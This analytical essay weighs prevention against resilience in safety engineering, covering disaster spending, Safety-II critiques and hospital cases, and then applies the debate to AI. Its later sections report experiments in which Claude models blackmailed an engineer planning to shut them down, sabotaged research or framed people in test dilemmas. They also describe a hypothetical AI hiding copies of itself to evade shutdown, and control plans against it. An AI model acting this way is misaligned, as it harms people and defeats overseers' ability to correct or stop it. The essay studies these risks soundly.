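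Federal budgets fit those incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. They reached that figure in four steps:

1. They compared each county's disaster damage with preparedness spending there over the two previous election cycles. A 1% increase in spending went with a 0.105% fall in damage.
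2. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so a fall of 0.105% was worth about $49.4 million.
3. A 1% increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.
4. Flood defences last longer than one cycle. Assuming that they lose 6% of their effect each year, and discounting future savings at 4% a year, the total comes to about $15.

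The $15 estimate is rough, since the margin of error in the first step alone allows a total from about $3 to $27. Healy and Malhotra also measured spending on a modified logarithmic scale but converted the result as if it were a plain percentage, which overstates the return in places where spending per person was very low. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar will prevent less damage if the government already funds the most urgent projects, though even a return of $3 would justify spending more.

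The benefit seems to have come from prevention in the strict sense. Spending on better response, such as training firefighters and planning for emergencies, had no detectable effect on damage when analysed separately. But the analysis counted only damage to property and crops, and much of the value of a trained rescue crew is in the lives it saves.

Voters rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, so voters weren't simply choosing recovery over prevention. They may have been responding to money they received themselves. Hardly any preparedness money goes to individuals, and the estimate for the part that does is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

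In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Patient people favoured preparedness more than others did, but people who had lived through a disaster did not. In experiments, support for prevention rose when the researchers described it as cheaper or more effective, and it rose by a similar amount among supporters of both main parties. Clear information about what prevention achieves may therefore increase support for it more than experience of a disaster does.

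The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* concludes that voters are more interested in preparedness than people had thought. According to the brief, legislators typically assume the public prefers relief. If voters do want preparedness, that assumption may limit preparedness spending more than voters' preferences do. The brief puts the return on preparedness at $4 to $15 per dollar spent.

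### Neglect without a doctrine

These studies show that ordinary incentives can leave prevention short of money and time, but not that resilience engineering causes the shortage. Du Pont's mechanics fell behind because of cost cuts that began in the 1970s, and all the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied took place before resilience engineering's founding book appeared in 2006.

Hospitals have similar pressures. Leveson describes American outpatient surgery units that introduced staffing ratios, checklists and pauses before operations because they were treating increasingly complex cases. Doctors and nurses often waived these safeguards to save time and money. The cause was pressure to treat more patients, not a programme to improve recovery from failures.

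Pressure for output also reduces the preparation that resilience engineers want. In the capability trap, organisations cut training along with maintenance, because neither helps to meet this week's target. A relief cheque sent after a flood doesn't help a town adapt during the next one, so it isn't resilience engineering. Organisations can therefore spend heavily on responding to failures while neglecting both prevention and the ability to respond well.

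But a history of neglecting prevention doesn't show that resilience programmes are harmless. If the prevention budget is already too small, cutting it further does more harm than cutting a generous one would. A programme that praises successful rescues could also strengthen the habit of promoting the people who perform them.

### The criticisms of Safety-II

Nancy Leveson and Dominic Cooper criticise Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal that safety work should aim for as many things as possible to go right. Leveson finds "go right" and "go wrong" too vague for engineering. For example, a chemical plant might meet its daily production quota more often while releasing more toxic waste, so more things would go right and more would go wrong.

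Hollnagel's 2014 definition of Safety-II refers to "intended and acceptable outcomes", which exclude a toxic release. But it still measures success by the number of such outcomes, so a plant with 364 good days and one catastrophic release has a 99.7% success rate. Managers who set budgets by that number could neglect the prevention of rare disasters and still appear to be doing well.

Leveson also says that Hollnagel misrepresents existing practice by describing the older approach, Safety-I, as mainly reactive. She says nearly every industry has put prevention first for at least a century. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before any outbreak occurs. A manager who believed Hollnagel's description might undervalue preventive work the organisation already does.

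In *Resilience Engineering*, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) take a different view, that health care has traditionally relied on reporting errors, assigning blame and investigating after the event. A hospital can sterilise its instruments every day and still handle drug errors this way. Leveson accepts that health care uses few formal methods of prevention.

Leveson also complains that the Safety-II literature tells managers to anticipate trouble without providing a way to do it. This is too strong, because Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) has analysts list what a system does, how each activity varies and how those variations might combine to cause trouble. Ale and colleagues point out that FRAM describes a system in words and diagrams, so engineers need an additional simulation to calculate how large the variations could become. Herrera and colleagues concede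 part of Leveson's point, writing that the field advocates looking ahead but that its methods mostly analyse past events.

Leveson's last main criticism concerns overconfidence. Staff who skip a step and see no harm conclude that skipping it is safe, which can stop being true when conditions change. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a patient to receive a massive overdose. Statistically, after 300 uses without an accident, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 100 per use. A team that studied only those 300 successes might see no reason to pay for a safeguard.

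However, researchers can study ordinary work without assuming that it is safe. Ale and colleagues, although critical of Safety-II, explain why such study is needed. Suppose investigators find that staff skipped a certain check before 80% of accidents. The check looks important, but if staff also skip it 80% of the time when nothing goes wrong, skipping it doesn't make an accident more likely. Only data on normal work can reveal this, so such data can direct prevention to where it does most good.

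Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, examined the evidence for Safety-II and two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence on whether any of their main ideas are valid, although safety regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had adopted them. Cooper calls the article a position paper, so it doesn't have the authority of a systematic search.

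The lack of evidence that Safety-II works doesn't show that it reduces prevention. Cooper also says that followers of these movements still use traditional methods for actual safety problems, and that pushing a system towards its limits creates a need for more controls. If so, resilience programmes leave preventive work in place or add to it, whereas Ale and colleagues expect them to reduce it. Each prediction could be right in some organisations.

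### The replies

Hollnagel's main reply, given in the 2015 paper, is that Safety-II should complement Safety-I. According to Cooper, Hollnagel wrote a year later that resilience engineering is "an alternative or complement" to safety. The choice of word matters because an alternative would replace existing work rather than add to it.

Resilience work takes time even when it is meant to complement prevention. If a safety manager with a 40-hour week starts spending eight hours observing normal work, those hours have to come from something else. They may come from paperwork that prevented nothing, which would be an improvement. Dekker's Safety Differently criticises excessive bureaucracy. But we can't infer which work a busy manager will drop from Hollnagel's intention to combine the two approaches.

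David Woods makes the opposite accusation, that organisations adapt less because they have faith in prevention. He thinks they too readily assume that surprises are rare, that prevention is working or that staff broke the rules.

Repenning and Sterman support part of this account, since the managers they studied repeatedly blamed workers for problems the system caused. But good prevention can be a sound reason to spend less on adaptation, and preparing for surprises should be a low priority if they are rare and do little harm. Woods calls all three assumptions wrong "empirically, technically, & theoretically", but the slides for *Resilience is a Verb* include no measurements of how often surprises occur or how much harm they do.

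The example in the slides is NASA, which lost three missions in 1999 and the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Woods argues that pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" had made NASA's systems increasingly brittle. That pressure resembles the production targets in the capability trap, which reduce both maintenance and training. The example doesn't show that spending on prevention had displaced spending on adaptation.

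### What researchers have measured

Herrera and colleagues reviewed 20 years of resilience engineering for the 2025 European Safety and Reliability Conference. They found several weaknesses, even though they work in the field themselves and chose the literature from its main contributors. They report that most work consists of specific case studies and that it remains unclear how the research benefits front-line staff. They want more solid evidence that the measures proposed to managers improve actual work. They also say that the field depends too heavily on a few prominent researchers and contains little self-criticism.

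Shipping research is often conceptual and has seldom included empirical data. Studies in Norway and Sweden found that health-care staff liked tools for discussing resilience, but their approval does not show whether the tools made patients safer. Earlier reviews of health-care research had called for trials of interventions and for methods beyond single case studies.

Another common tool is the Resilience Analysis Grid, a set of questions about how well an organisation anticipates, monitors, responds and learns. The answers show what people think the organisation can do at the time. According to Herrera and colleagues, Hollnagel based these four abilities on practical reasoning rather than data. The grid would not necessarily show a cut to a hospital's prevention budget, and the hospital's score could rise despite the cut.

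They also report a warning from Sidney Dekker, who developed Safety Differently, that promoting flexibility can make front-line workers responsible for safety. This could crowd out prevention, because an employer that praises nurses for coping with confusing equipment has less reason to replace it. Dekker also notes that people in the fishing industry defend flexibility because they accept danger, not because it makes the work safer.

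Herrera and colleagues report no comparison of prevention spending in organisations with and without a resilience programme. They did not search the literature systematically, so such a comparison may exist elsewhere. But the case studies, questionnaires and user feedback they describe could not detect resilience programmes crowding out prevention, even if this were common.

### What would count as evidence of crowding out

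A good test would record spending on prevention for several years before and after some organisations start a resilience programme, and over the same years in similar organisations that don't. Without a comparison group, general cuts could be mistaken for an effect of the programme. Suppose hospitals that adopt a programme reduce preventive work from 1,000 hours a month to 900, while other hospitals reduce it from 1,000 to 950. The programme then appears to account for only 50 of the 100 lost hours. Du Pont's comparison of its plants shows that companies can collect such data. Introducing the programme to organisations in random order would make the result more convincing.

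Researchers should measure the hours and money spent on prevention rather than its share of the safety budget, because that share falls when an organisation funds a resilience programme with new money, even if it cuts no preventive work. They should also define prevention in advance. Otherwise, a supporter and a critic of the programme could classify the same fire drill differently.

Spending has to be compared with harm, because a cut in prevention might be sensible:

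| Preventive work, relative to the comparison group | Serious harm, relative to the comparison group | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Harmful crowding out |
| Falls | Falls or stays the same | Effort may have moved to a better use |
| Stays the same or rises | Rises | The programme may do harm in some other way |
| Stays the same or rises | Falls or stays the same | No sign of crowding out |

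The study would have to continue long enough for neglect to have an effect, since skipped maintenance can look like a saving at first. Reported incidents would be a poor measure of harm, because a programme can change how willing people are to report them. Leveson cites an older study in which reported incidents fell but serious accidents increased under schemes that rewarded groups of workers for having few accidents. Deaths, major injuries and long outages would be better measures because they are harder to hide.

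Serious accidents are also rare, so researchers should look for earlier signs of neglect, such as how long an organisation takes to fix a known hazard. Uber has measured this delay for the weaknesses its tests found. If the delay grew after a company expanded its recovery team, but did not grow at similar companies, that would directly support the critics.

Existing hospital records may be enough for such a study, because hospitals switched from syringes to drip bags for vincristine at different times. Researchers could find out when each hospital switched and whether it had a Safety-II programme at the time. If hospitals with programmes switched later than similar hospitals without them, that would support the objection. Switching earlier would count against it.

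## The dispute applied to AI systems

Unlike hospitals and cloud companies, which can study long records of their own failures, AI developers have no such record for the systems that worry them most, because nobody has built those systems yet. They disagree about whether a written specification would help, much as other safety engineers do.

### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's answer

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI safety would succeed if the field adopted the practices of other kinds of engineering. In 2022 Achiam urged the field to "write a damn specification" that would run to hundreds of pages and set out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

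Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, answers that nobody could write such a document for the AI that matters most. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a capable person can.) Byrnes has worked on AI safety since 2021. Before that, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, the corona. Their method was roughly this:

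1. State exactly what the device must do, and every condition in which it must work.
2. Build a model that predicts the device's performance from the properties of its parts, including the chance that some parts fail.
3. Test the device under vibration, heat, vacuum and radiation, and compare the measurements with the predictions. A mismatch reveals something the engineers overlooked.
4. Assemble the device carefully, inspect it at every stage and study near misses.

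A sensor needs only a short specification. It must report a quantity at fixed intervals, with limited noise and drift, within a stated range of conditions. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written down how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. The AI would be valuable because it could do things its owners hadn't thought of. So even designers with unlimited time couldn't specify its work without first having all its ideas themselves.

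The probe then supports the case for prevention. Engineers could test the sensor against heat and radiation, but they couldn't test it in the corona, so it had to work on its first visit, and it did. An AI that acts on its own around the world and has a chance to seize power irreversibly would also have to behave well the first time, whatever tests it had passed.

Byrnes accepts the resilience argument's premise that nobody can write a complete specification, but rejects its conclusion. When a failure is unrecoverable, effort put into recovery can't reduce the loss, so more of it should go to prevention. Byrnes suggests that a specification might describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, but admits to not knowing how anyone would write or test one.

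The probe succeeded on the first attempt, but under conditions that Byrnes thinks AI lacks. The engineers knew exactly what the sensor had to do, and the physics of radiation is the same in a laboratory as near the sun. The comparison is better evidence of what first-attempt success requires than of whether anyone can achieve it with AI.

Some people expect AI to improve gradually and hope to learn from milder failures along the way. Byrnes compares this to testing whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by exploding one a tenth of the size, a test that could not settle the question. The comparison holds if a test can only pass or fail. But by Byrnes's own account of good engineering, a small test can also produce measurements to check against a theory, so gradual progress would help people who had a theory of how the AI works.

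The claim that there would be no second attempt also needs support. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that separate evidence is needed for a harmful AI's first failure, its spread, the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery, because even a global disaster need not be permanent.

### Forbidding outcomes, narrowing tasks and adding backups

Byrnes disputes the suggestion that an AI might need only a list of prohibitions, much as Bezos could run Amazon as he chose within the limits of the law. If the AI obeys only the letter of the rules, a clever one will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys their spirit, developers could replace the list with one rule, "Don't do bad things", because reliably following the spirit of one rule is no easier or harder than following the spirit of 300 pages.

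The dilemma is persuasive about obedience, but a long list can also clarify which actions are bad. An AI that sincerely tried to avoid bad actions would still need to know whether reading an employee's email to investigate a theft was one. A list can answer such questions, just as a handbook does for an honest new employee. It helps people say what they want, which is validation, even if it does nothing to make the AI comply.

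One reader of Byrnes's post recommends Leveson's approach of listing unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could occur. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, its designers treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. Designers can enforce some such rules from outside the AI, for instance by never connecting it to a power station's controls. Such a barrier doesn't depend on the AI obeying, but it limits what the AI can do, and an AI that runs a company would need broad access.

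Another reader proposes making AI reliable at narrower tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, when people will drive it fast in cold rain. Long tasks are also difficult, because an agent that takes 10,000 steps, with a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. That reliability is excellent for a chatbot that answers one question, but an agent that works for months would also need a way to catch and correct its errors. A reader who has worked on large cloud systems adds that each improvement beyond about 99.9% requires far more money than the last and a far greater sacrifice of features and speed of change.

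Redundancy might compensate for individual AIs that misbehave, but only if the AIs fail independently. A data centre could run thousands of AIs, and if 99.9% of them behave well, they could police the others, much as imperfect people can make up a sound institution. Ron and colleagues found shared mistakes even among programs written by different AI models, and copies of one model would probably share more. If the same situations mislead every copy, a vote among them will not catch the mistake.

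### Written rules that rely on judgment

OpenAI already publishes something like the document Achiam wanted, called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. A reader of Byrnes's post notes that writing such rules is a large part of safety work on current chatbots. The rules cover what a model should do when someone asks for a biological weapon or medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious.

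OpenAI once intended one section of its Model Spec to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026 it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company kept firm safety boundaries and a chain of command, which settles whose instructions prevail in a conflict, but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

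*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with gaps. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate, but one that privately decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's compromise is that the model should point out what a user may have overlooked and let the user decide. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind. The same approach applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec.

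Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, with the same absolute prohibitions, so the change is smaller than it may sound. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault in a document meant to guide judgment, because an example fills a gap only if two reasonable readings of a value would lead to different actions.

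Values are also harder to check than rules. A tester can count how often a model breaks a rule against revealing passwords, but has to judge whether a model acted with care. So relying on values moves some of the difficulty from writing the specification to verifying that a model meets it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec and is looking for new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

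Teaching a model judgment has something in common with both prevention and resilience. Developers do it before any failure occurs, as in prevention, but they hope to produce the ability to adapt that resilience engineers value in people. A model with good judgment would go around the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example even though nobody had given it a rule about vases.

### Whether taught principles carry over

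This approach works only if a model applies its principles in situations that its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models faced fictional dilemmas in which they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that Kyle, an employee, is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

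Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained versions of it on different sets of examples and repeated the test. They measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
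| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little until they included good reasons. The result for advice is more striking because the AI acts by itself in the test, while in the advice conversations it only talks and the person has to choose. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

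They also gave the models a broader automated assessment, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have thought the problem solved. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

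Written principles also had an effect. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't directly mention dilemmas like these. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents of this kind also affects what it learns afterwards. Two models given identical training in good behaviour can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications. Examples of behaviour alone therefore leave room for interpretation, and a written specification can influence how a model interprets them. This gives Achiam some support, because the specification can affect what the model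 learns as well as giving testers a standard to check against.

These experiments show that principles can carry over, but only to moderately different situations. The advice and the test differed mainly in form, since in both someone could reach a goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many sets of examples against the same test, which may overstate how well the best set works, though the broader assessment offers some protection. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating, and they warn that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

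Byrnes is concerned with a much larger step, from safe tests to a world full of autonomous AIs. Even after the best training in the table, the model misbehaved in about one test in 100. That rate gives little assurance where a single failure could be unrecoverable.

### Plans for response and recovery

Developers and governments can also prepare for the possibility that taught principles may fail. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies Wildavsky's case for resilience to AI. It criticises a Californian AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. The essay argues that society has to search for safety by letting parts of a system take risks, so it recommends open-source AI.

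The argument assumes that a failure stays within one part of the system, where other people can notice it and learn from it. Open-source AI only partly fits that assumption. Many people can find and report faults in a model that anyone may download, but the developer can't recall the copies if a fault is dangerous.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI systems to be *antifragile*, meaning they improve when something unexpected happens. They measure progress by the gap in value between the best possible plan and the plan that looks best to people with a mistaken picture of the world. If the best plan is worth 100 but developers choose one worth 60 because they have underestimated a rare danger, the gap is 40. Developers correct their picture as they discover such dangers, and the system is antifragile if the average gap falls over time.

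Jin and Lee say that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem they cite shows only that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some misunderstanding would make a disastrous plan look best. It doesn't show that developers will have that misunderstanding.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Developers would deliberately cause failures in simulations or small trials, invite outsiders to attack their systems, keep updating their tests and share what they learn. This resembles chaos engineering, and it assumes that the failures are small enough to recover from and similar enough to large ones to be instructive. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, fit this approach well. Users often find new ones within days of a fix, and developers can then update the model again.

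Learning from rehearsals is poorly suited to an AI takeover, because a rehearsal might differ from the real event in exactly the way that matters. Jin and Lee accept that learning from rare catastrophes is an open problem, and present antifragility as an addition to robustness rather than a replacement. Their measure is also weak here because it averages past gaps, and that average can keep falling until the day of an unrecoverable failure.

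*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses failures closer to the one Byrnes fears. In a loss of control, nobody is in charge of what the AI systems do any longer, and people can take charge again only at enormous cost or not at all. Gruetzemacher would prepare responses for the costly cases and change the world beforehand so that there are fewer cases where regaining control is impossible.

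The right response depends on whether an AI is resisting. Automated systems may simply interact too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. Circuit breakers can then disconnect them automatically, and people can reconnect them once they have found the cause. If an AI were resisting, officials would take increasingly drastic steps and keep each one in force until they had confirmed that it was safe to lift it.

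| Severity | If an AI is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches, points where a person must approve |
| Wider | Shutdown of networks and data centres | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
| Extreme | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

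The most drastic steps could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. The decision also depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Suppose a shutdown would do 100 units of damage and is certain to stop a takeover that would do 1,000. The shutdown is worth ordering once the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 10%. But Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down the power supply, and concedes that officials may not be able to get it quickly. If they wait for it, they may act too late.

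Preparation can make this choice easier. Gruetzemacher recommends securing supplies of food, medicine and power so that people can survive a shutdown. If doing so halved the harm from the shutdown in the example, officials could justify acting at a probability of 5%.

But a shutdown might not end the incident. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides copies of itself on people's devices, with a program that follows the news and restarts the AI when the networks reopen. Officials would have to replace the equipment to be nearly certain of removing the AI. The plan is therefore based on the assumption that people can reverse many accidental failures, but it offers more confidence in containing a resisting AI than in recovering from the incident.

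The measures against the impossible cases are prevention, although Gruetzemacher calls them resilience. Robots would stop working unless people renewed their authorisation at intervals, and power stations would have physical off switches that no hacker could bypass. Like the drip bag for vincristine, these barriers would work however the failure began. But Gruetzemacher also calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that would keep recovery possible. That raises the same problem of writing a complete specification, but for the world's infrastructure instead of one AI.

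Circuit breakers can also cause harm, because disconnecting an AI is a safe default only where people can manage without it. Gruetzemacher wants the breakers to disconnect the AI by default if they are compromised. At Cloudflare, software that stopped by default when a file failed a check caused a worldwide outage.

Most of these plans remain proposals. Gruetzemacher cites emergency frameworks by researchers at the policy institute RAND and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, but reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for making American society more resilient, but the public can't tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide.

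Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's updated Spec includes a recovery measure, which requires models to actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down and to flag evidence that they don't share people's aims. This helps with failures in which the model still cooperates, such as an honest mistake, but offers little protection against a model that has learned to resist.

### Noticing a failure in time

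All these responses begin after somebody notices a problem. Gruetzemacher leaves detection for later work and says that a response should still function when detection is poor. He also accepts that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide what to do.

AI agents already in use show the difficulty on a small scale. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed such agents. To oversee an agent, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. But a supervisor may see only the final result when the mistake happened earlier, in a task the agent gave to another program. A different company may hold the records, and the agent may act faster than anyone can review its work.

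Suppose an agent takes 60 actions a minute and a supervisor needs a minute to check each one. After ten minutes, the agent has taken 600 actions and the supervisor has checked ten. Someone can still undo changes to a document with a saved history, but nobody can take back emails containing private information. A sensible owner would let the agent edit freely but use prevention where recovery is impossible, by requiring approval before the agent sends anything.

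The workshop gathered expert opinion and didn't measure how often oversight fails. Checks on a model before its release also have gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on most of Anthropic's measures, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic. These gaps weaken any strategy that depends on detection.

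Some losses of control might never set off an alarm. Gruetzemacher describes people relying on AI a little more each year until they no longer have the skills or institutions to manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation isn't in itself a loss of control as long as people can still change the arrangement. A hospital could test whether it can still do so by running a ward without its AI tools for a day each year, while it still has staff who remember how to work without them.
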